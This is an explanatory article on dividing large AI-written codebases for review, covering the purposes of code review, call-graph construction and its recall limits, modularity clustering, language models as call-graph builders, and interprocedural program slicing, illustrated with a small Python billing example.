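# Splitting large AI-written codebases into parts that people and models can review

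## Why large AI-written code has to be reviewed in parts

In code review, developers other than the author read source code, usually before it becomes part of a shared program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first rigorous version to 1976, when Michael Fagan described a procedure in which a small group prepared, met face to face and logged every defect. Those meetings took a lot of staff time, and most teams have since moved to a lighter practice in which reviewers read the code at their own desks, when they have time, and type comments into a web tool.

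Reviewers normally read a change to a program. The author makes the edits on a branch, a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Reviewers approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. They mainly look at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, with a little unchanged code around them. These diffs used to be short. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median change modified 24 lines.

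### What review is for

Developers mostly say they review code to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their top reason. But when they sorted 570 real review comments by subject, only 14 percent concerned defects, most of them small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case. About twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. The share of comments about defects may have been low partly because the changes had few serious faults, but Bacchelli and Bird attributed it to the difficulty of understanding the changes. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and the reviewers they interviewed said that understanding was their main difficulty.

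*The End of Code Review* (2026) uses this record to argue that coding agents supersede human inspection. The record of human reviewers is fairly bad, at least for finding deep faults. But review has purposes besides finding defects, and if reviewers miss faults because they do not understand the code, one remedy is to give them code in a form they can understand.

Reviewers also check intent, since a change can run without error and still solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody had. This part of the job seems to be growing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. In it, 71 percent of those who answered the question agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent since AI tools began to write code.

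Review also guards against attackers, who have to get harmful code past whoever approves changes. SLSA (2025), a framework of security levels for the software supply chain, treats approval by two people as the strongest available control against many ways of tampering with source code, though its contributors have argued over the requirement because a project with one maintainer cannot meet it. Scorecard, a tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects, makes the more modest claim that a reviewer might notice an attack and that the prospect of review might deter the attacker. Its documentation also says that the reviewer may overlook the harmful code, may be working with the attacker, or may be the attacker using a second account.

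The last purpose of review is shared understanding. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to force developers to write code others could understand, though catching bugs was welcome. Review also meant that more than one person would know each piece of code. Scorecard gives no credit for reviews by bots, including AI ones, because they provide no confidence that a second person understands the change. Even if a model is good at finding faults, a team that relies on it for review may end up with a program that none of its members understands.

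### How much code there is, and how much reading

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run tests and open pull requests with limited supervision. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that AI tools, including autonomous agents, had a cumulative effect of 180 percent more commits, or saved sets of edits (reported in Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). Meanwhile, the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

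A count of commits doesn't measure their length, and the hours are self-reported, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading. Still, agents can increase their output far more than people can increase their working hours. Single changes have also been getting bigger, up to roughly one million lines for the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the Rust language.

AI-written code may also need closer reading than a colleague's code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that a person who edits unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the edit fails. But reviewers can approve an agent's change after the automated tests pass without understanding it, and can easily believe that they do understand it. Faulty code from a language model also looks plausible, because these models generate probable text. Spinellis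 bases the argument on psychological research into how people misjudge their own knowledge and trust automation too much. The argument is plausible, but the essay offers no experiment on programmers to support it.

Reviewers, whether people or language models, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they divide the code. Here, a *unit* is a piece of code that someone reviews as one thing, such as a function, a file, a module or a small change. A *batch* is the set of units that one reviewer gets at one time, and the *context* is everything the reviewer has in view while judging a unit.

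Dividing a codebase lets several reviewers share the work and lets each concentrate on a part small enough to take in at once. It does not reduce the total amount of code, and it may even add to the reading, because a small part can need a lot of context. One programmer told Bacchelli and Bird that a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more code than the change contains. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier findings that a change's size, its spread across files and its presentation all affect reviewers' load and the defects they detect.

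### A small example

A small unit can need a large context because its behaviour may depend on other parts of the codebase. A function may call another function or read data that another function wrote. A setting in a configuration file may switch a feature on. The build, the process that turns source files into a running program, determines which files are included. When one unit depends on another, this is called a *cross-unit dependency*.

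Here is a program of three files that has two of them.

```python
# prices.py
def total(order):
    """Return the sum of the prices in an order."""
    return sum(item.price for item in order)

# discounts.py
def rate(customer):
    """Return the customer's discount."""
    return 20 if customer.is_member else 0

# billing.py
import logging
from prices import total
from discounts import rate

def invoice(order, customer):
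    """Return the amount due after the discount."""
    t = total(order)
    r = rate(customer)
    logging.info("invoice for %s", customer.name)
    return t * (1 - r)
```

Members get 20 percent off, and `rate()` returns 20 for them, but the last line of `invoice()` needs the discount as a fraction, 0.20. When a member orders goods worth 100, the program bills 100 × (1 − 20) = −1,900 instead of 100 × (1 − 0.20) = 80.

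Each function looks right on its own. `rate()` returns twenty percent as 20, as many programmers would write it, and `invoice()` uses the usual discount formula, total × (1 − rate). A developer could fix the bug in either function, but someone has to decide whether twenty percent should be written as 20 or 0.2 before we can say which fix is correct.

A diff could introduce the same fault. Suppose that `rate()` used to return 0.20 and a pull request titled "Return discounts as whole percentages" changes it to 20. The diff has one removed line and one added line in `discounts.py`, and both match the title. `billing.py` does not appear because the pull request doesn't change it. Kamalı and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of pull-request review, where a reviewer can spot a mistake inside the diff fairly easily, but a change can break a distant module that the diff does not contain.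 Tracing such effects by hand would require a mental model of how the whole system executes, and reviewers seldom have time to build one during an ordinary review.

### Dividing a codebase and dividing a change

The two versions of the discount fault belong to different tasks. In one, a reviewer has to work out what an existing codebase does, with no earlier version to compare it with. The reviewer can divide the code by file, by chain of function calls, or by the path of a single value through the program, and can use several of these methods in turn. The main risk is that some lines won't fall into any part, so nobody will read them.

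The other task is reviewing a change to an existing program. The units are smaller changes, and reviewers judge what difference each one makes to a program that people presumably already trusted. This saves a great deal of reading. But some edits make sense only together, such as a new function and the calls to it, so a careless split produces units that no one can judge. Code outside the change can also stop working even though it belongs to no unit, as in the pull request above, where nobody edited the line that goes wrong.

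When an agent writes an entire program, or translates one into another language, nearly every line is new, so reviewing the diff mostly means reviewing the whole codebase. In a translation, the old version helps only as a record of what the new one should do.

### What a review in parts has to establish

Whichever task it is, a set of separate reviews adds up to a review of the whole only if it establishes three things.

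**Each unit matches its description.** The reviewer checks a unit's code against its description, for example that `total()` adds up the prices and returns 0 for an empty order. This works well with small units, and it makes up most of what people call code review. All three functions in the example pass this check.

**The units agree at their boundaries.** Each unit's output has to be what the next unit needs, in the same form and with the same meaning. The example fails here, partly because `rate()` is described as returning "the customer's discount", which could be a percentage or a fraction. A *contract* removes this ambiguity by stating what a unit may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its results. Had the description read "the discount as a fraction between 0 and 1", a reviewer looking only at `discounts.py` could have seen that 20 was wrong. With a contract, reviewers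 can check each file separately. Someone still has to write the contract, and someone has to make sure that the reviewers on both sides are using the same one.

**The whole does nothing else.** A program can do everything its description promises and more besides. The log line in `invoice()` looks harmless, and it has no effect on the amount due, so a reviewer checking the arithmetic will skip it. Whether it is harmless depends on where the log goes and who can read the customers' names in it, which cannot be determined from the three files. This claim matters most where malice is possible, and it is the hardest to establish because it concerns the entire program and no particular line can be checked for it. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in one unit has learned only a little about what that unit does in combination with the others.

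### Terms for judging the tools

Except in small programs, people usually find dependencies with tools, which work in one of two ways. One is *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. A static tool can list every place that calls `rate()`, which would lead a reviewer from the one-line diff to `billing.py`, but the list would not necessarily reveal the fault. A type checker, a common static tool that checks that functions receive the right kinds of data, would pass all three files because 20 and 0.20 are both numbers.

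*Dynamic analysis* runs the program and observes what happens in those runs. Billing a member for an order of 100 exposes the fault, but billing a non-member for the same order doesn't, because `rate()` returns 0 and the program correctly bills 100 × (1 − 0) = 100. Someone who tested only non-members would miss the fault.

A static analysis is *sound* if it misses nothing that can happen when the program runs. If a sound tool lists the functions that might call `rate()`, every real caller is on the list. The list is usually longer than the set of real callers, because it includes any caller the tool cannot rule out, even if no run ever reaches it. Dynamic analysis records only what happened in the runs someone tried, so it can miss what happens in other runs.

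Most real tools fall in between, and researchers measure where with two fractions. *Precision* is the share of reported items that are real. *Recall* is the share of real items that the tool reports. If a program has 10 real faults and a tool reports 20, of which 8 are real, the tool's precision is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a full list of the real faults, which hardly anyone has outside of experiments with planted faults.

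A sound analysis has 100 percent recall for the kind of thing it looks for. Any tool could reach that figure by reporting every line, but its precision would be so low that the reviewer would have to read the whole program. Low recall is more damaging than low precision to the claim that a program does nothing else, because a single missed path makes that claim false.

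## Call graphs: how they are built, how they divide code, and what they miss

A reviewer who gets a one-line change to `rate()` needs to know which functions rely on it. The usual way to find out is to use a *call graph*, in which each function is a node and an arrow from one function to another means the first may call the second. The graph of the billing program has arrows from `invoice()` to `total()`, `rate()` and the library function `logging.info()`, and one from `total()` to Python's built-in `sum()`. The reviewer can follow the arrow into `rate()` backwards to find `invoice()`.

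Most tools build the call graph by static analysis, which can only approximate it. *Total Recall* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) defines the true graph as all the calls that occur in at least one possible run from a given entry point, the function where execution starts. No algorithm can compute that set for every program, so on some programs any tool will include calls that no run makes or miss calls that some run makes.

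### Building the graph

Direct calls, in which the code names the function, are easy to trace. For `total(order)`, the tool looks up what `total` means in `billing.py`, finds the import line and draws an arrow to the function in `prices.py`. This lookup is enough to build the billing program's call graph.

Call graphs are harder to build when several functions share a name. Suppose the program represents customers as objects, and each class of customer has its own discount method.

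```python
class Customer:
    def rate(self): return 0

class Member(Customer):
    def rate(self): return 0.20

class Wholesaler(Customer):
    def rate(self): return 0.35

def invoice(order, customer: Customer):
    t = total(order)
    r = customer.rate()
    return t * (1 - r)
```

The call `customer.rate()` could run any of the three methods. Researchers have developed several ways to narrow this down, mostly for languages such as Java, where programmers must declare each variable's type.

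*Class hierarchy analysis* uses only the declarations. The code declares `customer` as a `Customer`, so the object may belong to that class or any class derived from it, and the tool draws three arrows. This takes little compute because the tool doesn't analyze what the program does with its objects.

*Rapid type analysis* also checks which classes the program creates objects of. If no line creates a `Wholesaler`, no run can reach that class's method, so the tool drops the arrow. This adds little work because the tool only has to keep a list of the classes it has found in use.

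*Points-to analysis* finds what each variable may hold by following each object from the line that creates it through assignments, arguments and return values. If the only call to `invoice()` comes from the members' checkout page, `customer` can only be a `Member`, and only the arrow to `Member.rate()` remains. This analysis takes much more computation, because every new arrow can carry objects to new places and the tool has to repeat the work until nothing changes. The simplest version also combines all calls to a function. If the guest checkout calls `invoice()` too, the tool draws arrows to both `Customer.rate()` and `Member.rate()`, even if the reviewer is interested in only one of the pages. *Context-sensitive* versions analyze the two calls separately, which takes still more computation.

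Helm and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by running four Java programs on large collections of inputs, recording the calls, and comparing them with graphs from several analysis frameworks. One program was Batik, a graphics toolkit of about 179,000 lines. The OPAL framework produced the following graphs of Batik, including calls inside Java's standard library.

| Method | Arrows | Precision | Recall |
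|---|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy analysis | 5.0 million | 0.9% | 93.1% |
| Rapid type analysis | 313,800 | 9.1% | 59.5% |
| Points-to analysis | 128,800 | 21.6% | 58.2% |

The precision figures are lower bounds, because an arrow counts as false if no recorded run used it. Still, five million arrows are too many to plan a review around. The careful method also took a lot of computation. Another framework, WALA, failed to finish a points-to graph of Batik within three hours, with 400 gigabytes of memory available.

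The drop in recall is more surprising, because in theory rapid type analysis removes only arrows that no run can use. Helm and colleagues found one explanation in Xerces, a library that reads XML files. Their test program created a central Xerces object from a class name stored as text. OPAL's rapid type analysis found no line that created such an object, so it discarded the object's methods. Its graph of the core of Xerces was empty, as was every points-to graph. WALA's version of rapid type analysis treats object creation differently, and it found every method in the recorded runs. Two implementations of the same algorithm can therefore produce graphs that cover very different amounts of a program.

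Some false arrows can be deleted after the call graph is built. In *Striking a Balance*, Utture, Liu and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to build a program that deletes arrows likely to be false. When they added it to a tool that looks for null-pointer errors, where code uses an object that does not exist, the tool's false-positive rate fell from 73 percent to 23 percent. However, a program that deletes arrows aggressively also deletes real ones.

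### When the program picks the function from a table

Programs can also choose a function while they run. Here `invoice()` finds the discount function in a table, by customer type.

```python
RATES = {"member": member_rate, "guest": guest_rate}

def invoice(order, customer):
    t = total(order)
    r = RATES[customer.kind](customer)
    return t * (1 - r)
```

The name `member_rate` no longer appears inside `invoice()`, so a tool that handles only direct calls draws no arrow between the two functions. If someone then changes `member_rate()` to return 20 instead of 0.20, a reviewer who uses the tool to look up the function's callers will get an empty list and could reasonably conclude that the change affects nothing.

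A tool that follows assignments does better. It records that the table holds both functions and draws an arrow to each, because it cannot determine `customer.kind` before the program runs. With forty types of customer, it would draw forty arrows. Each arrow may represent a call that some customer triggers, but the reviewer of `invoice()` would have to consider forty functions instead of one.

*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python tool of the same name that works roughly this way. The tool first builds an *assignment graph*, which links each variable, parameter and return value to whatever the program may assign to it. It passes over the program until this graph stops changing. Then, for each call, it draws an arrow to every function that the called name could stand for. PyCG ignores conditions and loops, so if one branch of an `if` statement sets a variable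 to the function `member_rate` and the other sets it to `guest_rate`, a call through that variable gets an arrow to each. On 12 small test programs that keep functions in tables, PyCG drew no false arrows and missed real ones in only one program. An older tool, Pyan, missed some in half of them.

### Units and a reading order

Reviewers can use a call graph to divide a codebase in several ways. A unit can be a single function, or an entry point together with everything it can reach, such as all the code that runs when a customer checks out. Grouping code by entry point also produces a list of functions that no entry point seems to reach. Some may be dead code, but others may run through calls that the tool missed, so someone has to read them too.

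The graph also gives reviewers an order for reading the units. In *callee-first* reading, they read a function only after reading the functions it calls. This is impossible if functions call each other in a circle. Suppose `price_bundle()` calls `price_item()` for each item in a bundle, and `price_item()` calls `price_bundle()` when an item is itself a bundle. Neither can come first, so the tool merges them into one node and a reviewer reads them together. Once the tool has merged every such circle, the graph has no loops, so reviewers can start with the nodes that call no others, then read each remaining node after the ones it calls.

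After reading each unit, the reviewer writes a short summary for whoever reads its callers. In the original billing program, reviewers would read `total()` and `rate()` first, in either order, and then `invoice()`. The wording of a summary matters, as it does in a contract. The reviewer of `invoice()` could catch the fault from "returns 20 for members" but not from "returns the customer's discount". Reading callees first saves a lot of context, but it relies on reviewers choosing the right details to pass on before they know what the callers need.

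A false arrow can make functions appear to call each other in a circle when they don't, and a graph with as many false arrows as the Batik graphs could merge large parts of a program into a single unreadable node. A missing arrow is harder to notice, because the reviewer reads a caller without a summary of something it calls, and nothing in the batch shows that a summary is missing.

Ibrahimzada (2024), in *Program Decomposition and Translation with Static Analysis*, used the same order for translation. He split 20 Java projects into about 60,000 methods and compared how many whole files and single methods would fit into a language model with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, or short chunks of text. About 28 percent of files were too long, compared with 0.14 percent of methods. The average method took up 5 percent of the space, which left room for information about the methods it called. He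 then had a model translate one project from the bottom of its call graph upwards. The model could process all 22 files this way, including 8 that had previously been too long, but he did not check whether the translations were correct. Newer models accept far more text, so the length limit matters less now. The results show that callee-first units are small enough to leave room for context, but not whether anyone judges them better in that order.

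People who read unfamiliar code for a living seem to work in the opposite direction, from the top down. *Understanding Codebase like a Professional! Human–AI Collaboration for Code Comprehension* (Gao, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight code auditors, most of whom check smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. The auditors typically began with the documentation and the overall structure, including which functions call which, then moved on to the important modules and variables, and only then checked individual lines. This order makes sense for someone who has to decide what a program is for and where a mistake would be serious, because both are difficult to learn from the bottom of the graph. However, eight interviews cannot establish that it finds more faults. A reviewer could also combine the two orders by skimming downwards to learn the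 program's purpose and then checking upwards.

### Grouping functions by modularity

Single functions are often too small to hand out one at a time, so a team needs to group them into batches, ideally keeping functions that call each other together. One common measure of how well a division does this is *modularity*, usually written Q, which ignores the direction of calls.

```
Q = sum over all clusters c of [ L_c / m − ( d_c / 2m )² ]
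```

Here m is the number of links in the whole graph, L_c is the number of links inside cluster c, and d_c is the sum of the link counts of the functions in the cluster, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The second is the share expected there if every link were cut in half and the halves were joined at random. A high Q means the clusters contain many more links than expected by chance.

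In a program with six functions, A calls B and C, and B calls C, which makes a triangle. D, E and F form another triangle in the same way. C also calls D, which is the only one of the seven links that crosses between the triangles. If each triangle is a cluster, it has 3 links inside, and the link counts of its functions add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Each cluster then contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179 to the modularity Q, so Q ≈ 0.357.

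Other divisions score lower. Putting all six functions in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Moving C to the second triangle gives Q ≈ 0.122, with two links crossing between clusters. A large graph has far too many divisions for software to try them all, so it searches for a good one by making small changes that raise Q.

In a large codebase, the clusters with the highest modularity can be too big for a reviewer, and someone then has to run the procedure again inside each one. This happens because merging two clusters raises Q whenever the number of links between them is greater than d₁d₂/2m, where d₁ and d₂ are the link counts of the two clusters. If those counts stay the same, the threshold falls as the program's total number of links, m, grows. For the two triangles the threshold is 49/14 = 3.5, and they share only one link, so they stay apart. If the same six functions belonged to a program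 with 100 links and had no links to the rest of it, the threshold would be 49/200 ≈ 0.25, and putting both triangles in one batch would give the higher score.

Modularity also counts every link equally. In the call from C to D, one function might use a percentage where the other expects a fraction, and the division into triangles puts that call on the boundary. Having few crossing links leaves few calls to check between parts, but a reviewer still has to see both sides of each one or rely on a contract for it.

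### What static graphs miss

All of these divisions inherit the gaps in the graph. Some gaps come from *reflection*, in which a program finds a function or class by a name it holds as text. In Python, `invoice()` could contain the line `getattr(discounts, customer.kind + "_rate")(customer)`. When `customer.kind` is "member", this line builds the name "member_rate" and calls the function with that name. Even a text search for `member_rate` would not find this call. PyCG ignores the effects of `getattr` and of `eval`, which runs text as code.

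*Callbacks* cause a similar problem. A program passes a function to a library, which calls it later, for example when a payment arrives. The call is in the library's code, so a tool that has only the program's own source can't detect it. PyCG draws an arrow to a function whose source is missing, but none out of it. Plug-ins are harder to trace because the program may load them from a folder or a list in a configuration file, and the set can differ between installations. The build can also generate code after the tool has examined the source.

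Calls between languages and between services are also hard to trace. If `invoice()` requests the discount from another server, the source contains a call to a networking library and a web address, while the function that computes the discount may be in a different repository and a different language. Compiling several languages to a common form does not necessarily help. Python, Ruby, Clojure and Groovy programs can run on the Java virtual machine, the program that executes compiled Java, so Java's analysis tools can read their compiled code. But *Evaluating Call Graph Construction for JVM-hosted Language Implementations* (2015) found the call graphs unsound for all four languages, partly because of reflection.

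A tool could close these gaps by drawing an arrow to every function that a call might reach. If it cannot determine which function a `getattr` call will find, that could mean every function in the program. As *NoCFG* (2021) points out, a graph in which every function calls every other is sound, but it provides no basis for dividing the code.

Most practical tools therefore leave some arrows out on purpose. In 2015, Livshits and colleagues published a manifesto naming this practice *soundiness* and asking tool builders to state openly which language features they leave out. A "soundy" analysis handles most of a language soundly but deliberately omits features, such as reflection, that would make it too slow or too imprecise. Sui (2021), in *An Investigation into the Unsoundness of Static Program Analysis*, cites the manifesto for the claim that no single tool soundly handles all the complex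 features of real languages.

Soundiness is probably a good tradeoff for a reviewer looking for honest mistakes, but a worse one when someone may be hiding something, because the omitted features are public knowledge. *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018) notes that malware often uses reflection to conceal its intent, and that call graphs without reflective calls are of limited use for analyzing such malware.

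### How much they miss

Li Sui, Jens Dietrich and two colleagues measured the gap for Java in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020). They ran 31 programs with both the programs' own tests and automatically generated ones, recorded which methods ran, and checked whether static call graphs built with the Doop framework reached those methods. The median recall was 0.884, so the graph for the median program missed about 12% of the methods that ran.

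In Sui's thesis, turning on Doop's support for reflection raised median recall to 0.935, but the analysis then failed to finish within six hours for 11 of the 31 programs. Context-sensitive analysis made almost no difference to recall. The causes of missed methods overlap: about half involved calls that the Java virtual machine makes itself, with no corresponding line in the program, 40 percent involved objects that came from code written in other languages, and only about 8 percent involved direct use of reflection to call a method. These gaps matter somewhat less to a reviewer because only about a fifth of the missed methods belonged to the applications or their third-party libraries, and the rest were in Java's own libraries.

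These recall figures depend on which runs the researchers recorded, and Helm and colleagues worked out by how much. Suppose the recorded runs contain 80 percent of the true arrows, and the static graph contains 90 percent of the recorded ones. The static graph then contains at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the true arrows. It may also contain anywhere from none to all of the 20 percent that the runs missed, so its true recall is between 72 and 92 percent. In practice, nobody knows what share of the true arrows the runs contain, though more varied inputs raise it.

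Recorded calls are also useful in the review itself, because they are all real and adding them to a static graph raises its recall without adding false arrows. In Sui's study, the static graphs missed more of the methods run by the programs' own tests than of those run by the generated tests. This suggests that existing tests are good at reaching the code that static tools handle badly.

For Python, results depend heavily on the test. Salis and colleagues gave PyCG 112 tiny programs, each built around one feature of the language. It drew no false arrows in 111 of them and missed nothing in 103. They also tested it on five real packages of up to about 3,200 lines, after one of the researchers had drawn each package's graph by hand, which took about ten hours per package. On these, PyCG's precision was 99.2 percent, but its recall was 69.9 percent. Recall was 20.6 percent for Pyan, on the packages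 it could process, and 14.4 percent for a third tool, Depends. The tiny programs show which features a tool supports but not how often real code uses the others.

PyCG's precision was not high everywhere either. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) compared it with a newer tool, Jarvis, and found whole-program precision of only 0.19 for PyCG and 0.35 for Jarvis. The two differed mainly because PyCG ignores the order of statements. If a variable holds one function and later a different one, PyCG draws arrows to both functions for every call made through that variable.

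*NoCFG* gives a formal proof that its method is sound, but the tool's recall was 89.0 percent on five real Python projects, measured against calls recorded during tests. It missed calls because it lacked support for reflection. Precision was 89.7 percent.

Progress since then is hard to judge from the common benchmark. *CPyGraph* (2026), which describes a new Python analyzer, reports the same totals on the 112 tiny programs as PyCG did five years earlier. But it reports 100 percent recall on its own benchmark, which also covers data and control flow.

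### Language models as graph builders

Unlike a conventional tool, a language model can guess what `customer.kind + "_rate"` is likely to produce, so it might fill in some of the missing arrows. Early results were discouraging. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on small Python and JavaScript programs. PyCG and its JavaScript counterpart, Jelly, consistently beat the models at building call graphs, although the models were better than conventional tools at inferring what type of data each Python variable holds.

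Newer models still make many mistakes. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 2,129 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, drawn from real projects, and compared their answers with the calls recorded when each program ran. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average precision of 65.8 percent and a recall of 81.9 percent. GPT-5.4 had a similar recall, 78.4 percent, but a precision of only 48.7 percent. The programs averaged about five functions and three arrows each, so these models were missing or inventing arrows in code that a person could read in a few minutes.

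The precision figures are probably too low for the purposes of review. Li and colleagues ran each program on one input and counted an arrow as false if that run did not use it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 listed a call in an `if` branch that did not run. A reviewer would want that arrow, since another input could trigger the call. Other errors were only differences in notation, such as naming a class where the answer key had the method that creates its objects. On the other hand, the prompt contained one question for each function known to make calls, so the models did not have to find the callers themselves.

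Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on about 8,500 similar programs with worked explanations. Its precision rose from 41.9 to 80.7 percent and its recall from 52.8 to 63.6 percent. The trained model drew far fewer false arrows but still missed more than a third of the real ones, so it is a poor basis for deciding what a reviewer can skip.

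## Program slicing: extracting the code that bears on one question

A call graph leads the reviewer of `rate()` to `invoice()`, but it does not show which lines of `invoice()` use the discount. This hardly matters in a six-line function, but in a function of six hundred lines the reviewer needs a way to find the ones that affect the amount due. *Program slicing* starts from one value at one point in the program and collects the statements that can affect it.

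*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) presented slicing as a way to divide a program for human readers. Programmers have to design functions and modules, but a tool can find slices automatically in existing code, so slicing suits code that nobody on the team wrote. In an earlier study, Weiser found that experienced programmers slice programs mentally while debugging.

A reader first chooses a *slicing criterion*, a pair (i, V) in which i is a statement and V is a set of variables. A slice is the original program with zero or more statements deleted, such that the variables in V still have the same values at statement i on every input for which the original finishes. Every program is therefore a slice of itself, and the practical problem is to find a small slice.

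Weiser's slices are programs that can run. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) defines a slice more loosely, as the parts of a program that may affect the values at some point of interest. That is enough for reviewers, who read the slice and don't need to run it.

### Data dependence and control dependence

Here is `rate()` again, written with an `if` statement.

```python
def rate(customer):
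    r = 0                      # line 1
    if customer.is_member:     # line 2
        r = 20                 # line 3
    return r                   # line 4
```

Line 4 has a *data dependence* on line 3 because line 3 sets `r`, line 4 uses it, and the program can go from line 3 to line 4 without setting `r` again. Line 4 also has a data dependence on line 1 because the program skips line 3 for a guest, leaving `r` at 0. If line 3 were outside the `if`, every run would overwrite the 0, and the data dependence on line 1 would disappear.

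Line 3 has a *control dependence* on line 2, because the condition on line 2 decides whether line 3 runs.

A *program dependence graph* has a node for each statement or condition in a function and an arrow for each dependence. To compute a slice, the tool marks the criterion, follows the arrows backwards and marks everything it reaches. Starting from `r` on line 4, it marks all four lines. The tool follows each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

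### Slicing the invoice

A backward slice of the original billing program can start from the amount that `invoice()` returns. The last line uses `t` and `r`, so the tool marks the two lines that set them. Those lines use the results of `total()` and `rate()`, so it marks the code in both functions too. This is the resulting slice.

```python
# prices.py
def total(order):
    return sum(item.price for item in order)

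# discounts.py
def rate(customer):
    return 20 if customer.is_member else 0

# billing.py
from prices import total
from discounts import rate

def invoice(order, customer):
    t = total(order)
    r = rate(customer)
    return t * (1 - r)
```

The slice is a good unit for finding the discount fault because it puts the 20 a few lines from the formula that needs 0.20. The two come from different files, so a reviewer who divides the code by file would see them separately.

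The slice omits the log line because that line sets nothing the last line uses. (A tool that also tracks errors might keep it, since `invoice()` would return nothing if the logging call failed.) A reviewer who sees only this slice won't know that the program writes customers' names to a log. If someone replaced the log line with code that sent the customer's card number to an outside server, the slice would stay the same. A slice can show that the program computes the amount correctly, but not that the program does nothing else.

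One remedy is to compute a separate slice for every output. Weiser did this with 19 student compilers of 500 to 900 statements each. He sliced each program at every output statement, which gave about 37 slices per program, and merged those that were nearly the same, which left about 10. On average, only 9 statements in each program belonged to no slice. Most were unfinished functions that returned immediately or loops that calculated statistics the program never printed.

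In the billing program, the log call would get its own slice, and a reviewer of that slice would see the customer's name. Any line that was in none of the slices could not affect an output, if the tool had found every dependence. But someone has to list the outputs first, and in a modern program these include network requests, database writes and commands to the operating system. If an attacker's code sends data through an operation that isn't on the list, that code may not appear in any slice.

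### Functions that several others call

A program dependence graph covers a single function, so it cannot produce the invoice slice, which crosses from one function into another. Weiser handled this by creating new slicing criteria in every function that calls the current one or is called by it, slicing on those too, and repeating until no new criteria appeared. This method finds all the relevant code, but it also collects irrelevant code when several functions share a helper.

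```python
def fraction(percent):                      # line 1
    return percent / 100                    # line 2

def discount(customer):                     # line 3
    p = 20 if customer.is_member else 0     # line 4
    return fraction(p)                      # line 5

def sales_tax(region):                      # line 6
    q = 25 if region == "north" else 10     # line 7
    return fraction(q)                      # line 8
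```

Suppose a reviewer wants to know what affects the discount on line 5. The tool enters `fraction()` through its result and finds that the result depends on `percent`. It then finds two calls that supply `percent`, on lines 5 and 8. If it follows both, the slice of the discount will include the sales tax and everything that determines the customer's region. No run of the program could follow this path, because when `discount()` calls `fraction()`, the result returns to `discount()`, not to `sales_tax()`.

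Horwitz, Reps and Binkley solved the problem in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990) with a *system dependence graph*. It joins the graphs of the separate functions with arrows for calls, arguments going in and results coming out. It also has *summary edges*, which connect an argument of a call to the call's result whenever the function's result can depend on that argument. Line 5 has one from `p` to the value of `fraction(p)`.

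The tool then computes the slice in two passes.

1. In the first pass, it goes backwards from the criterion and may move up from a function to its callers, but it may not go down into the functions it calls. When it meets a call, it uses the summary edges to step over it. Starting at line 5, it steps over `fraction()` to `p`, marks line 4, and moves up to whatever code calls `discount()` and supplies the customer.
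2. In the second pass, it starts from everything it has marked so far and may go down into called functions, but never up to callers. It enters `fraction()` from line 5, marks lines 1 and 2, and has to stop at `percent`.

Neither pass reaches `q`, so the sales tax stays out of the slice. The restrictions also don't make the tool miss any real dependences. If a real chain of dependences enters a function and comes out again, it has to come out at the same call, and the summary edge already covers that. The rest of the chain goes up through zero or more callers and then down through zero or more called functions, which is the order of the two passes.

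Horwitz and colleagues used an example program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10, in which two parts share an addition function. When they sliced on the variable that counts upwards, Weiser's method returned the entire program. Their own method left out the running total, which has no effect on the count. Lakhotia's *Improved interprocedural slicing algorithm* (1993) later combined the two passes into one that follows each arrow at most once.

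### Other slices for other questions

All of these slices run backwards from a value, but some review questions need a different kind of slice. The examples in this table refer to the version of `rate()` with the `if` statement.

| Kind of slice | Review question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | What could affect this value? | From `r` on line 4: all four lines |
| Forward | What could this statement affect? | From line 3: line 4, then the two lines of `invoice()` that use the discount |
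| Chop | How can this value reach that operation? | From the customer's membership to the amount due |
| Dynamic | What affected this value in one particular run? | For a guest: lines 1 and 4 |
| Thin | Which statements produced or copied this value? | From `r` on line 4: lines 1, 3 and 4 |

For a pull request, the forward slice is probably the most useful. If someone changes line 3 from 0.20 to 20, the forward slice from that line includes `t * (1 - r)` in `billing.py`, which now gives the wrong result but does not appear in the diff. A call graph would lead the reviewer to the right function, and the forward slice narrows the search to two of its lines.

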